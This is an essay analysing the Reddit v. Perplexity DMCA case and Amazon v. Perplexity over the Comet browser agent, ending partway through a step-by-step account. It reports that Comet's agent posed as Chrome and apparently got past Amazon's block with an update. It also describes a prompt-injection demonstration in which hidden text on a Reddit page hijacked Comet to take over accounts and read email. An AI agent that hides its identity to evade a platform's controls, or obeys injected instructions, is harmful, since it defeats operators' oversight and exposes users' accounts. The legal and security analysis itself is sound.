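The defendants had argued that SearchGuard does not control access, since anyone can search Google and read the same results. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition system that opens the door of a house to residents but not to other visitors. This part of the ruling matters most for disputes about automated access, because it means the law can protect a page from software even when any person can read it. Whitford (2026), in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, calls the interpretation broad and expects that it could help plaintiffs in other cases about AI training. Critics had feared a similar outcome from the start. Two days after Reddit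 sued, Techdirt published Mike Masnick's article *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025).

Perplexity's argument about ownership was stronger, I think it is fair to say, than its argument about public access.

The statute refers to the authority of the copyright owner, and neither Reddit nor its users helped design SearchGuard. Perplexity argued that Reddit would have no say if Google decided to admit visitors it now blocks. Reddit had needed a subpoena to find out how the system worked.

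Engelmayer held that a copyright owner did not need to have approved the specific measure, as long as it had broadly authorised measures to control access. Reddit had plausibly alleged a chain of permission. Users grant Reddit rights in their posts through its user agreement, and Reddit's contract with Google limits how Google may use the posts and requires it to protect them from unauthorised access.

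The same point explains why Google's own lawsuit against SerpApi had a different result at the dismissal stage. A federal court in California had dismissed Google's DMCA claims less than two weeks earlier, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026). Google built and runs SearchGuard, but it had alleged only that it "had licenses" for the content in its results, without describing their terms. Reddit, which doesn't run SearchGuard, had described the terms. A publisher that places its own CAPTCHA in front of its own articles would presumably avoid this problem.

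Reddit's right to sue was also in dispute. Khaleghy, quoted by PR Newswire (2026), accused Reddit of trying to monetize what millions of people had posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith". Reddit had added a claim to its complaint that it wrote tens of thousands of posts and comments itself, which Perplexity dismissed as a minuscule fraction of billions. Engelmayer accepted those posts as one basis for the suit, and noted that section 1203 of the DMCA lets "any person injured" bring a claim, whether or not that person owns the copyright. He also found it plausible that Reddit was injured because Perplexity had less reason to buy a licence if it could use SerpApi, and because scraping undermined Reddit's promise that users can delete what they have written, which matters to people who discuss subjects such as addiction or trauma. He rejected SerpApi's objection that search excerpts are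 too short for copyright, because the rule against protecting short phrases concerns names and slogans of a few words.

Perplexity's main defence was that it had not circumvented anything. It described itself as the last link in a long chain, saying that others had got past SearchGuard and it had only received the results. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports its argument that this part of the DMCA contains no secondary liability, so a company cannot be liable for someone else's circumvention. Perplexity cited appeals court decisions that the rule does not cover people who use a work after someone else has bypassed its protection. On this view, the trap post did not hurt Perplexity's case even if Reddit had interpreted it correctly, because it showed only that Perplexity had used the text.

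Perplexity first made this argument in January, and Reddit changed its description of Perplexity's role when it amended its complaint in February. The original complaint accused Perplexity of buying SerpApi's services, while the amended one accused it of running the searches itself with SerpApi's tool, which lets customers choose settings such as location and language. Perplexity called the change a "find and replace" and complained that Reddit had not identified a single search. Engelmayer found the new allegations sufficient because Perplexity was plausibly a direct circumventor if it set the parameters and ran the queries. Loeb & Loeb notes that he distinguished between those who make such a tool and those who use it.

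| Claim | Defendant | Outcome on 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Circumventing an access control, section 1201(a)(1)(A) | Perplexity and SerpApi | Proceeds |
| Trafficking in a tool that defeats access controls, section 1201(a)(2) | SerpApi | Proceeds |
| Trafficking in a tool that defeats copying protections, section 1201(b) | SerpApi | Dismissed, because SearchGuard does not restrict what people do with results once they have them |
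| Unfair competition and unjust enrichment, under New York law | Perplexity and SerpApi | Dismissed, because federal copyright law displaces them |
| Civil conspiracy, under New York law | Perplexity and SerpApi | Proceeds |

### Perplexity's position after the Oxylabs order

Search Engine World's *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss* stresses that the July ruling does not establish that Perplexity broke the law. Reddit still has to prove the facts Engelmayer assumed. SerpApi's records would be the most useful evidence, since they should show whether Perplexity ran searches through the tool and which Reddit excerpts came back. If they showed instead that Perplexity bought results SerpApi had already collected, its defence about the chain would look much stronger.

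Perplexity has not softened its position. In a statement quoted in Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*, it said that Reddit was claiming control over public pages it does not own, through a security tool it did not create, on behalf of users who had not consented. In November 2026, Perplexity gave up an attempt to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose after Reddit objected that the firm had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

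Oxylabs separately tried to leave the case and largely failed. Koenig (2026) reported on 3 December that the court would not excuse the company simply because it also offers its services for legitimate purposes or because it is based in Lithuania. The reported order concerns Oxylabs, and Perplexity's position appears unchanged since July: it must answer the circumvention and conspiracy claims, and no court has decided whether either is true.

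## How Amazon and Perplexity came to court, 2024 to November 2025

Amazon and Perplexity were in conflict before Comet existed. In November 2024 Perplexity offered its paying subscribers Buy with Pro, which ordered goods from Amazon for them. The orders went through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, including some with Prime, Amazon's paid membership. Amazon later complained in a letter from its lawyer, Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), that this broke the Prime terms and could make it hard for customers to return their purchases.

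Amazon contacted Perplexity about the feature on 19 November 2024, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which describes the later court complaint. By Amazon's account, Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the Amazon store until the two companies had settled on terms. Amazon says the promise covered all AI agents, but neither Kaba nor PPC Land quotes a document that records it. The scope matters because a promise only to stop buying through Perplexity's own accounts would not obviously cover a browser that works in the customer's account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of a later appeal ruling, mentions only that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be authorised to use the store, and such a refusal is easier to establish than a promise by Perplexity.

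### Comet, the block and the update

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025, at first to subscribers who paid $200 a month. By early August Amazon had noticed the browser's agent at work in its store. The agent was hard to identify because Comet sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome. According to the complaint, as quoted by PPC Land, engineers spent "significant time" on network traffic and browser data before they could tell the agent's fingerprint from the activity of ordinary customers.

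On 4 August, the day Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of using stealth crawlers, Amazon told Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, that agents in the Amazon store had to operate transparently and that Perplexity was not permitted to deploy Comet's agent there. Amazon alleges that Shevelenko replied that Comet was not "agentic", which would have contradicted Perplexity's marketing.

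On 19 August Amazon introduced a technical barrier to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet, and the agent could get in again. Amazon says Perplexity wrote the update to get past the barrier. The timing suggests it did, but browser makers release updates often. Kaba does not explain how the barrier worked or what Perplexity changed, and without those details an outsider cannot judge whether the update did anything else.

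Amazon then raised the matter with Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, on 12 and 29 September. Amazon claims in its complaint that he did not deny that Comet was using the store without identifying itself, and that he offered no legitimate justification. On 2 October Perplexity made Comet free for everyone, which let far more people send its agent to Amazon.

Kaba's letter, sent on Friday 31 October, gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 3 November to confirm that it would comply. On Tuesday 4 November, Amazon sued in federal court in San Francisco under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* quotes the complaint's claim that Perplexity's trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick".

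### What Amazon demanded

In the letter, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify its agents whenever they operated in the Amazon store, respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do there, and stop evading Amazon's technical measures. Much of the letter is about transparency, but the demand to respect Amazon's decisions has larger consequences, because Amazon could still refuse an agent that had identified itself.

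Even if Comet's agent had identified itself, Amazon's terms would probably not have allowed it to buy anything. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), an alert from another law firm, notes that the terms also confine agents to the public parts of the site, and buying happens inside an account. Unless Amazon made an exception, an agent that followed the terms could compare products for its user but not buy them.

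Amazon described what it wanted differently in its letter, public statement and complaint. In the letter, it said it was enthusiastic about AI agents and invited their makers to talk. In its public statement, it said it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether. In the complaint, it asked the court to bar Perplexity from accessing its protected systems "using AI agents" and from giving others the means to do so. The wording that PPC Land quotes has no exception for agents that identify themselves. Amazon also wanted Perplexity to destroy any data it had unlawfully obtained, list every Amazon account that Comet had accessed, and pay damages.

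### Amazon's reasons

Amazon's letter gave security as one of its main reasons. Kaba wrote that Perplexity's terms of use and privacy notice grant it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories from people who use Amazon or other sites, while disclaiming responsibility for the security of that data. Kaba was describing what the terms allow, and did not claim to have found Perplexity collecting passwords.

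He had more evidence about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words, and it cannot reliably tell which words are instructions to follow. Security researchers had reported several such weaknesses in Comet. In a demonstration by Brave, which makes a competing browser, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained hidden instructions. Comet followed them, which let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from the user's Gmail. PPC Land dates Brave's disclosure to 20 August 2025, the same day as the update that got past Amazon's barrier. Kaba also cited a report that Comet had opened a link in an obvious phishing email and asked its user for bank credentials.

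An attacker who controlled the agent in this way could order goods to another address or post fake reviews in the customer's name. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer who sympathises with users against websites, accepts that the danger is real but doubts that it explains the lawsuit. Ordinary browsers also have security holes that could let attackers take over a shopping session, and the author asks whether Amazon worries about those browser makers too. Part of the answer, as the post explains, is that browser makers can usually repair an ordinary hole, while nobody yet has a complete defence against prompt injection. If Comet identified itself, Amazon could watch its sessions more closely or ask the customer to confirm an order, but this would not protect the customer's email from an attack that begins on Reddit.

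Amazon also said that Comet made shopping worse because the agent might miss the best price or delivery method, and customers might not see important product information. Kaba's most specific example was that Comet did not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way to the customer, an option that can save time and packaging. Some of this is surely true of an early product. But as Educated Guesswork points out, customers open Amazon in Comet deliberately. They have chosen the agent's way of shopping over Amazon's and can go back at any time.

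The complaint added a reason that was not in the letter. Advertisers pay Amazon to show ads to people, so Amazon has to detect and remove the ads an agent loaded before it bills the advertisers. Amazon put its losses at well over $260,000. That is tiny compared with the $17.7 billion it earned from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and the case was clearly about more than recovering those losses.

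### Perplexity's answer

Perplexity replied on 4 November in a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation". The passage quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) refers only to a "legal threat" that had arrived that week, meaning the letter, although some reports treat the post as a response to the lawsuit. Perplexity did not immediately comment when Reuters asked about the lawsuit.

In the post, Perplexity presents the dispute as one between Amazon and its own customers, who, it says, have a right to choose their AI assistant. It calls the assistant a "user agent", an old technical term for a browser, and distinguishes it from crawlers and scrapers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, Perplexity claims that such an agent "has exactly the same permissions you have" and works only at the user's request. Perplexity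 had said much the same to Cloudflare in August about the software that fetches pages for its answer engine. The claim goes much further when applied to Comet, because an Amazon customer's permissions include spending money from a saved card.

Perplexity said that Comet stores credentials only on the user's device. This addresses the concern about passwords but not prompt injection, in which the attacker does not need the password because the agent is already logged in.

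Perplexity spent much of the post on Amazon's motives. It argued that easier shopping should mean more sales, so a shop that turns an agent away must care about something else, and it suggested advertising. It quoted Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, who had just told investors that advertising on Amazon brought "a return on advertising spend that's very unusual". Many searches on Amazon return sponsored products high on the page, and an agent looking for the cheapest suitable item can ignore them. Amazon confirmed in its complaint that visits by agents are worth less to its advertising business than visits by people, which partly supports Perplexity's argument. But a company with a commercial motive can also have a good security argument.

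### Why Comet used Chrome's user-agent string

According to ForkLog, Perplexity said its agent did not have to identify itself as AI because an assistant acting under a person's direction inherits that person's rights. Amazon answered that other companies' agents do identify themselves.

Comet's use of Chrome's string looks less sinister alongside other browsers' practices than it does in the complaint. Comet runs on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome, and other Chromium browsers also use Chrome's string. Vivaldi mostly does, and Brave does much of the time. Their makers have learned that many sites check the string and withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, even ones that would display the page perfectly. Educated Guesswork offers this as context for Comet, but Perplexity is not reported to have given it as a reason.

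The custom explains why a new browser would call itself Chrome while a person is using it, but not why it would have to keep the same string when the agent takes over. According to the complaint, other browsers with AI agents send a distinct string for requests the agent starts, which lets them stay compatible the rest of the time with sites that are strict about which browsers they accept.

Perplexity's own practice was also inconsistent. Its answer engine identifies itself as Perplexity-User when it fetches pages, even though those requests also start with a user's question. If a human instruction removed the need for a name, the answer engine would not need one either. Perplexity more likely treated Comet differently to avoid being blocked. Ropes & Gray, summarising the appeals court's account of the facts, writes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify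 the assistant and block it. Amazon had already refused to authorise Perplexity's agents, so Perplexity had good reason to expect a block.

### What both sides accept

Perplexity has denied breaking any law. It argued in court that Amazon was trying to stop its own customers from using AI agents, according to Daily Journal's *Amazon, Perplexity spar over AI agent access in hacking claims*. But the companies agree on more of the facts than their language suggests.

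| Point | Amazon's account | Perplexity's side |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works in logged-in Amazon accounts | Yes, without Amazon's authorisation | Yes, at the customer's request |
| The agent does not identify itself to Amazon | Yes, and this is deception | It has no duty to do so |
| Amazon objected before the lawsuit | Repeatedly, from November 2024 | The appeals court accepted that Amazon refused authorisation before Comet's release |
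| Perplexity promised in 2024 to keep agents out of the store | Yes | No public answer reported |
| The August update was meant to defeat the block | Yes | No public answer reported |
| Perplexity's servers receive customers' passwords | Its terms would allow it | No, they stay on the device |
| Customers are worse off | Yes, in security and in service | No, shopping becomes easier |

The companies' supporters disagree about how much private information reaches Perplexity. News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group that filed a brief supporting Amazon, wrote that Perplexity had "concededly obtained" account details, shopping history, payment information and shipping addresses. If that is right, Perplexity had admitted nearly everything Amazon alleged on this point. McSherry and colleagues, who support Perplexity, cite the same court record to argue that no part of Comet accesses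 a customer's past purchases or full card number unless that information is on a page the user has opened or told the assistant to open.

The two versions are compatible. Perplexity's servers receive some of what is on the page, and if the customer asks the agent to reorder last month's coffee, that page may well be the order history. The narrower version rules out Perplexity searching through accounts on its own initiative, and none of Amazon's reported allegations describes it doing so.

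### Amazon's own shopping agents

Perplexity also attributed Amazon's demand for identification to competition. Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, recommends items and manages carts inside Amazon's store, so it needs no one else's permission. Buy For Me, which Amazon launched in April 2025, is harder to reconcile with Amazon's argument because it shops on other companies' websites.

Buy For Me is part of Shop Direct, a programme in which Amazon shows its customers products from other retailers' sites. According to Bizcommunity's *Online retailers push back against Amazon Shop Direct*, some of these listings have a button that sends an AI agent to place the order on the retailer's own site. Amazon passes on the customer's payment and delivery details in encrypted form, and the customer never leaves Amazon. The company was still testing both features with some US users in early 2026.

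By then, some retailers had discovered that Amazon's Buy For Me tool was offering their products without their consent. Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery but not on Amazon, noticed a burst of orders around Christmas 2025 from email addresses made up of gibberish followed by "buyforme.amazon". Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that she did not mind at first, since "we were getting customers", but then people began to complain about listings that Amazon's software had generated. Amanda Stewart, the founder of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, found 4,000 of her products on Amazon, according to The Decoder. She had received about 16 orders through Buy For Me since November. BusinessCloud, citing the Financial Times, reports that other sellers said customers had ordered goods that were out of stock or wrongly priced.

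Modern Retail (2026) spoke to five merchants who objected to appearing on Amazon without their permission. Amazon told the publication that the programmes bring small businesses new customers, that it had received positive feedback, and that it promptly removes any business that opts out by email.

These merchants' objections resemble Amazon's objections to Perplexity. In both cases an outside company sent software to buy from a shop without asking, and the shop complained of bad information and interference in its relationship with its customers. Buy For Me is even more like Buy with Pro, the feature that started the dispute in 2024, because both placed orders under identities that the technology company controlled instead of the customer's own. Amazon also enrolled retailers automatically, without a decision from them, although it had said in its statement about Comet that apps which buy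 for customers should "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate", and had given food delivery apps and restaurants as an example.

In two respects, Amazon's conduct is still better than the conduct it alleges against Perplexity. Merchants can identify Amazon from the "buyforme.amazon" address on an order, although only once the order has arrived. Amazon's stated policy is also to stop if a merchant refuses, whereas Perplexity continued after Amazon had refused it several times. But merchants have to know about the arrangement to refuse it, and GeekWire reports that some learned of it only when strange orders arrived.

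## The March 2026 order that barred Comet from Amazon accounts

On the day it sued, Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side while a case is undecided. To get one, Amazon had to show that it was likely to win, that it was likely to suffer harm that money could not repair later, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that the order would serve the public interest. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, found that Amazon met all four requirements, according to MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026). She ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. Her decision depended mostly on Amazon's chance of winning, which depended on a 2016 ruling about Facebook.

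### What Amazon had to show

The CFAA is a criminal law, but a company that suffers a loss from a breach can also sue under it. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) sets out what Amazon had to show:

- Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
- It did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had.
- It thereby obtained information from a protected computer, a term that covers practically any machine connected to the internet.
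- Losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

The parties disputed whether Perplexity or its users accessed the Amazon accounts, whose authorization counted, and which costs qualified as losses. They did not dispute that Comet's agent operated inside the accounts.

Congress never defined "without authorization" in the CFAA. It passed the first version of the law in 1984 after a series of computer break-ins, as McSherry and colleagues recount. The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager gets into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, also worried lawmakers. A House committee called the film realistic and compared the new offence to breaking and entering. At the start of 1986 the internet linked only about 2,000 networks, and people rarely used a computer that belonged to someone else. Now they do so every time they open a web page, so a broad reading of "without authorization"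 could make much ordinary behaviour illegal. Courts also read the CFAA the same way in lawsuits and prosecutions, as the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) points out, so a ruling for Amazon would affect what counts as a crime.

The CDAFA, section 502 of California's penal code, forbids accessing a computer or network knowingly and without permission. An owner who suffers damage or loss as a result may sue. Unlike the CFAA, the CDAFA defines access. Its broad definition includes giving a computer instructions, causing output from it and communicating with it. This wording could more easily cover a company whose software sends instructions to a user's browser.

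### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a site where people could see their friends' updates from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it launched a promotion that users could agree to share with their Facebook friends by clicking a button marked "Yes, I do!" Facebook's systems then sent form emails and internal messages that named Facebook as the sender and Power as the host of an event. More than 60,000 of the emails went to addresses outside Facebook. According to Midpage's *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. Power admitted that it had kept copying data from Facebook and had bypassed the blocks.

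The companies went to court after negotiations failed. In July 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Power had broken both the CFAA and section 502. The users had given Power permission, but the court held that this was "not sufficient to grant continuing authorization" once Facebook had expressly revoked its own permission. The users' consent had protected Power until it received the letter. Power was liable only for what it did afterwards, according to FindLaw's (2016) summary of the decision.

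The judges compared Power to someone who has a friend's permission to borrow jewellery from a safe deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun. Seyfarth Shaw's *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016) used the image in its headline. The friend can lend the jewellery, but the bank still decides who may come in. Although a borrower with a shotgun is obviously dangerous, the court's rule did not require Facebook to show that Power was dangerous.

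Facebook also had to prove a loss. According to Fenwick's *Accessing a Website After Receiving a Cease and Desist Letter*, it did so by showing that an employee had spent "many hours" analysing, investigating and responding to Power's actions.

The ruling alarmed people who had no sympathy for Power. Seibler and Howe (2016), in *Who Determines Computer Crimes*, quote the law professor Orin Kerr, who thought the ruling seemed to make it "a federal crime to visit a website after being told not to visit it."

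### Van Buren and hiQ

Later decisions narrowed the law, though they did not overrule Power Ventures. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the CFAA when he looked up a number plate in a police database for money. He had broken his department's rules, but his login worked and he was entitled to use the database. The court called its test "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular part of it. It worried that a broader reading would attach criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

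hiQ Labs, a data company, had collected public profiles from LinkedIn and continued after LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of Van Buren, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit again upheld an injunction against LinkedIn, as IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* explains. Anyone with a browser could read the profiles, so there was no gate for LinkedIn to close, and its letter could not create one. The judges distinguished Power Ventures on the ground that Power had gone into password-protected profiles.

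After hiQ, a website operator in California that wanted to use the CFAA against unwelcome software had to require a login as well as send a cease-and-desist letter. Anyone can look at Amazon's products, but only a logged-in customer can see past orders or buy something with a saved card. Amazon conceded, according to the ACLU, that the CFAA does not apply to public websites, but it still objected to Comet reading product pages while a customer was logged in. McSherry and colleagues reply that a public page does not become protected just because the reader has logged in. That seems right, and under hiQ it would let Comet compare products but not use a customer's account to buy them.

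### Chesney's findings

Chesney treated Comet much as the Ninth Circuit had treated Power. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity, through Comet, entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant*). She also found that Perplexity obtained private account information and sent it to its own servers to carry out users' requests. Before suing, Amazon had refused Perplexity access, and under Power Ventures that refusal overrode the customer's consent.

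Her finding assumes that Perplexity itself accessed Amazon. On the desktop version of Comet, the customer's browser contacts Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never do. The assumption therefore needed an argument, but the published accounts of the order don't report one.

Chesney counted as loss the "numerous hours" Amazon's employees had spent on tools to block Comet and detect its later visits, and concluded that Amazon had spent "significantly more than $5,000". Perplexity objected that Van Buren had described the CFAA's losses as technological harms, such as damage to a computer or its data, and Comet was not accused of breaking anything. Chesney acknowledged that Van Buren had raised the question and that the Ninth Circuit had commented on it in hiQ, but she still accepted Amazon's costs. If staff time is enough, the $5,000 requirement is easy to meet, since an operator paying $100 an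 hour reaches it after 50 hours of work on keeping the software out.

Section 502 made this part of the case easier for Amazon. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that California courts have long accepted the cost of investigating and responding to unwanted access as a loss, and that *Van Buren* does not bind them when they interpret state law.

The remaining requirements followed largely from the finding that Perplexity was probably breaking the law. Chesney held that Amazon faced irreparable harm because Perplexity had made clear that it would not stop unless a court ordered it to. Earlier decisions from her district had treated continued unauthorised access after a cease-and-desist letter as irreparable harm in itself.

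Perplexity said an injunction would make it lose users, market share, its "first-mover advantage" in AI shopping and its whole multimillion-dollar investment in Comet. The last claim was hard to believe, since Comet is a general browser. Chesney noted that it could still use the entire web outside Amazon's password-protected accounts. She added that harm from a party's own illegal conduct deserves little protection, citing a 2017 decision about the film-filtering service VidAngel.

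Perplexity argued that consumer choice and innovation were in the public interest. Chesney weighed these against the public's interest in protecting computers from unauthorised access, and sided with Amazon.

### What Perplexity had to stop and destroy

The order barred Perplexity from entering, or trying to enter, Amazon's protected systems with AI agents. It also barred Perplexity from using, creating or taking over Amazon accounts to give its agents access. The order's definition of an AI agent, quoted by PPC Land, covers any software deployed through Comet that can act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" on other companies' websites for a user. A Comet user could still log in to Amazon and shop by hand.

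The order, like the one Amazon had requested, made no exception for agents that identify themselves. Chesney's reasoning depended on Amazon's refusal to authorise access, so an agent that identified itself after such a refusal would still be unauthorised.

Perplexity also had to destroy every copy of the Amazon customer data it had obtained through the agent, including copies held by web hosts, proxy services and other suppliers. It had to tell its officers and employees about the order and certify that it had complied. The certificate was due 30 days after the appeals court ruled on a temporary stay.

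A court that grants a preliminary injunction often requires the winning side to post a bond, which compensates the other side if the injunction proves to be a mistake. Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond, basing the figure on its market valuation, which was $21 billion early in 2026. Chesney required no bond. She reasoned that the injunction did not threaten the whole company or all of its investment in Comet, and that Perplexity had not given her enough information to estimate what it would lose from Amazon accounts alone. Perplexity might have done better with a smaller request supported by sales or usage figures.

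### Objections to the order

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the American Civil Liberties Union each led a group of organisations that urged the Ninth Circuit to reverse Chesney's order, in briefs filed on 8 April. In June, Kieran McCarthy, writing on a law blog run by Eric Goldman, called the order "a shockingly poor effort to grapple with CFAA applicability to agentic AI technology".

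McCarthy thought anyone familiar with the CFAA would have expected the result, because courts have almost always found a violation when a company ignores a cease-and-desist letter and continues to use a login. He objected that Chesney had applied the old rule without asking whether the new facts were different, though he did not accuse her of misreading Power Ventures. Her opinion does not discuss whether an agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant with borrowed credentials, whether carrying out a customer's instructions differs from copying data, or whether the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has any bearing. McCarthy allowed that some of this may have come up at the hearing.

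McCarthy asks why a customer who may log in to Amazon and buy a toaster may not have software do it. Under the order, the customer may not because Amazon has refused permission. McCarthy wants courts to separate malicious automation from "disclosed, user-directed software", and he accepts that websites have real interests in preventing fraud and in knowing when an automated system is inside an account. Comet was directed by users but not disclosed, so it would have met only half of his description.

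McSherry and colleagues argue that Chesney misunderstood how Comet works. In their view, the user accesses Amazon and Perplexity merely supplies the tool, as Mozilla supplies Firefox. They warn that a rule against supplying such tools could also cover password managers and screen readers, which change how people use websites too. They cite a 2020 letter in which Facebook threatened the makers of the Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws over a tool that changed how users saw Facebook. Perplexity argued similarly in its opening brief on 1 April that the agent does nothing a person with a web browser would not do, according to Mealey's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

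The ACLU likewise argues that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when it opens, at the user's request, what the user may open. It cites Power Ventures, but that decision only partly supports the argument, because it let Power rely on its users' permission only until Facebook's letter arrived. The ACLU's objection to the letter is more persuasive. If access becomes a crime when a company writes to forbid it, private companies decide what is criminal, and they may forbid access for any reason, including to avoid scrutiny. Journalists and researchers use automated tools to study discrimination and pricing on large websites, sometimes through volunteers' accounts. The ACLU cites a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled, often because researchers feared being sued. The survey measured fear of lawsuits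 from X in general, so it doesn't show how much of this disruption comes from anti-hacking law.

The public-interest finding drew the most criticism. The Supreme Court has held that an injunction does not follow automatically once a court finds that someone broke the law. McSherry and colleagues say that Chesney treated it as automatic anyway, because the public interest she identified, preventing unauthorised access, was just the purpose of the statute. She could have considered evidence about competition. They cite an estimate that airlines' success in undermining fare-comparison services cost consumers $7.3 billion a year. That estimate is little help in judging what Comet would save Amazon's customers, but it does show that there was a competing public interest to weigh.

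### The case for the order

A district judge in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions whether or not she likes them, and Power Ventures matched Amazon's case closely.

| Point | Power Ventures | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Users' permission | They clicked to share the promotion | They told the agent what to do |
| Password-protected accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Written refusal | Letter in December 2008 | Letter in October 2025, after earlier warnings |
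| Technical block | Blocked IP addresses, which Power got around | A barrier in August 2025, which an updated Comet got past |
| Loss | Staff time | Staff time |
| Purpose of the access | To bring users' data into Power's own service and promote it | To carry out users' shopping tasks |

Amazon relied on this resemblance when it defended the order on appeal, calling Comet "a textbook violation" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The technical block also weakens the complaint that Amazon had made access a crime merely by sending a letter, because Perplexity knew that Amazon objected and had seen it act on the objection.

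McCarthy puts the most weight on the last row. Power built a competing service and used its users' contacts to advertise itself, whereas a Comet user is still shopping on Amazon. But the holding in Power Ventures was based on Facebook's refusal to allow access and does not appear to depend on Power's motives.

The table omits a more important difference, which is whose computer sent the requests. Facebook had tried to stop Power by blocking IP addresses, which makes sense only if the requests came from machines that Power used. Requests from desktop Comet come from the customer's own computer. In August 2026 the appeals court reversed Chesney because it considered the user, not Perplexity, to be the one accessing Amazon. In March, however, no court had applied these precedents to an AI agent, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes. I think that Chesney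 read the law reasonably as it stood, but that she should have explained why she considered Perplexity, rather than its users, to be the one accessing Amazon.

### The stay

Chesney had suspended her order for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit for a longer pause. She refused to suspend it for the whole appeal, for the same reasons she had issued it.

On 16 March, the day before the injunction was due to take effect, the Ninth Circuit put it on hold with an administrative stay, which pauses an order while judges consider a request and gives little indication of who they think is right. Judges Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay issued the stay, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the injunction would remain on hold during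 the appeal, but under the text quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), the pause would last only until the court had ruled on Perplexity's motion for a longer one.

Perplexity got the longer stay, which kept the injunction suspended until the court decided the appeal, according to Jones Day. The injunction therefore never took effect, as Ballard Spahr (2026) confirms. Comet's agent could keep shopping in Amazon accounts, Perplexity did not have to destroy any data under the order, and the lack of a bond cost it nothing.

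## The Ninth Circuit's reversal of August 2026

The stay kept Chesney's injunction on hold until 4 August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote for a three-judge panel that Amazon was unlikely to win under either anti-hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers through Comet. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The ruling concerns a browser that runs on the user's own machine, and the court's reasoning depends heavily on which computers exchange data with each other.

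### One purchase, step by step

Shopping on Amazon with Comet involves three computers: the customer's, which runs the browser and its assistant; Perplexity's server, which runs the AI models; and Amazon's server.

Suppose a customer who has already logged in to Amazon wants a bicycle pump. Going by Smith's account and by PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), which summarises the company's opening brief, the purchase would go roughly like this:

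1. The customer clicks a tab in the corner of the browser window to switch the assistant on, and asks it to buy a cheap bicycle pump on Amazon.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon. Amazon's server sends the page to the customer's computer, and the browser displays it.
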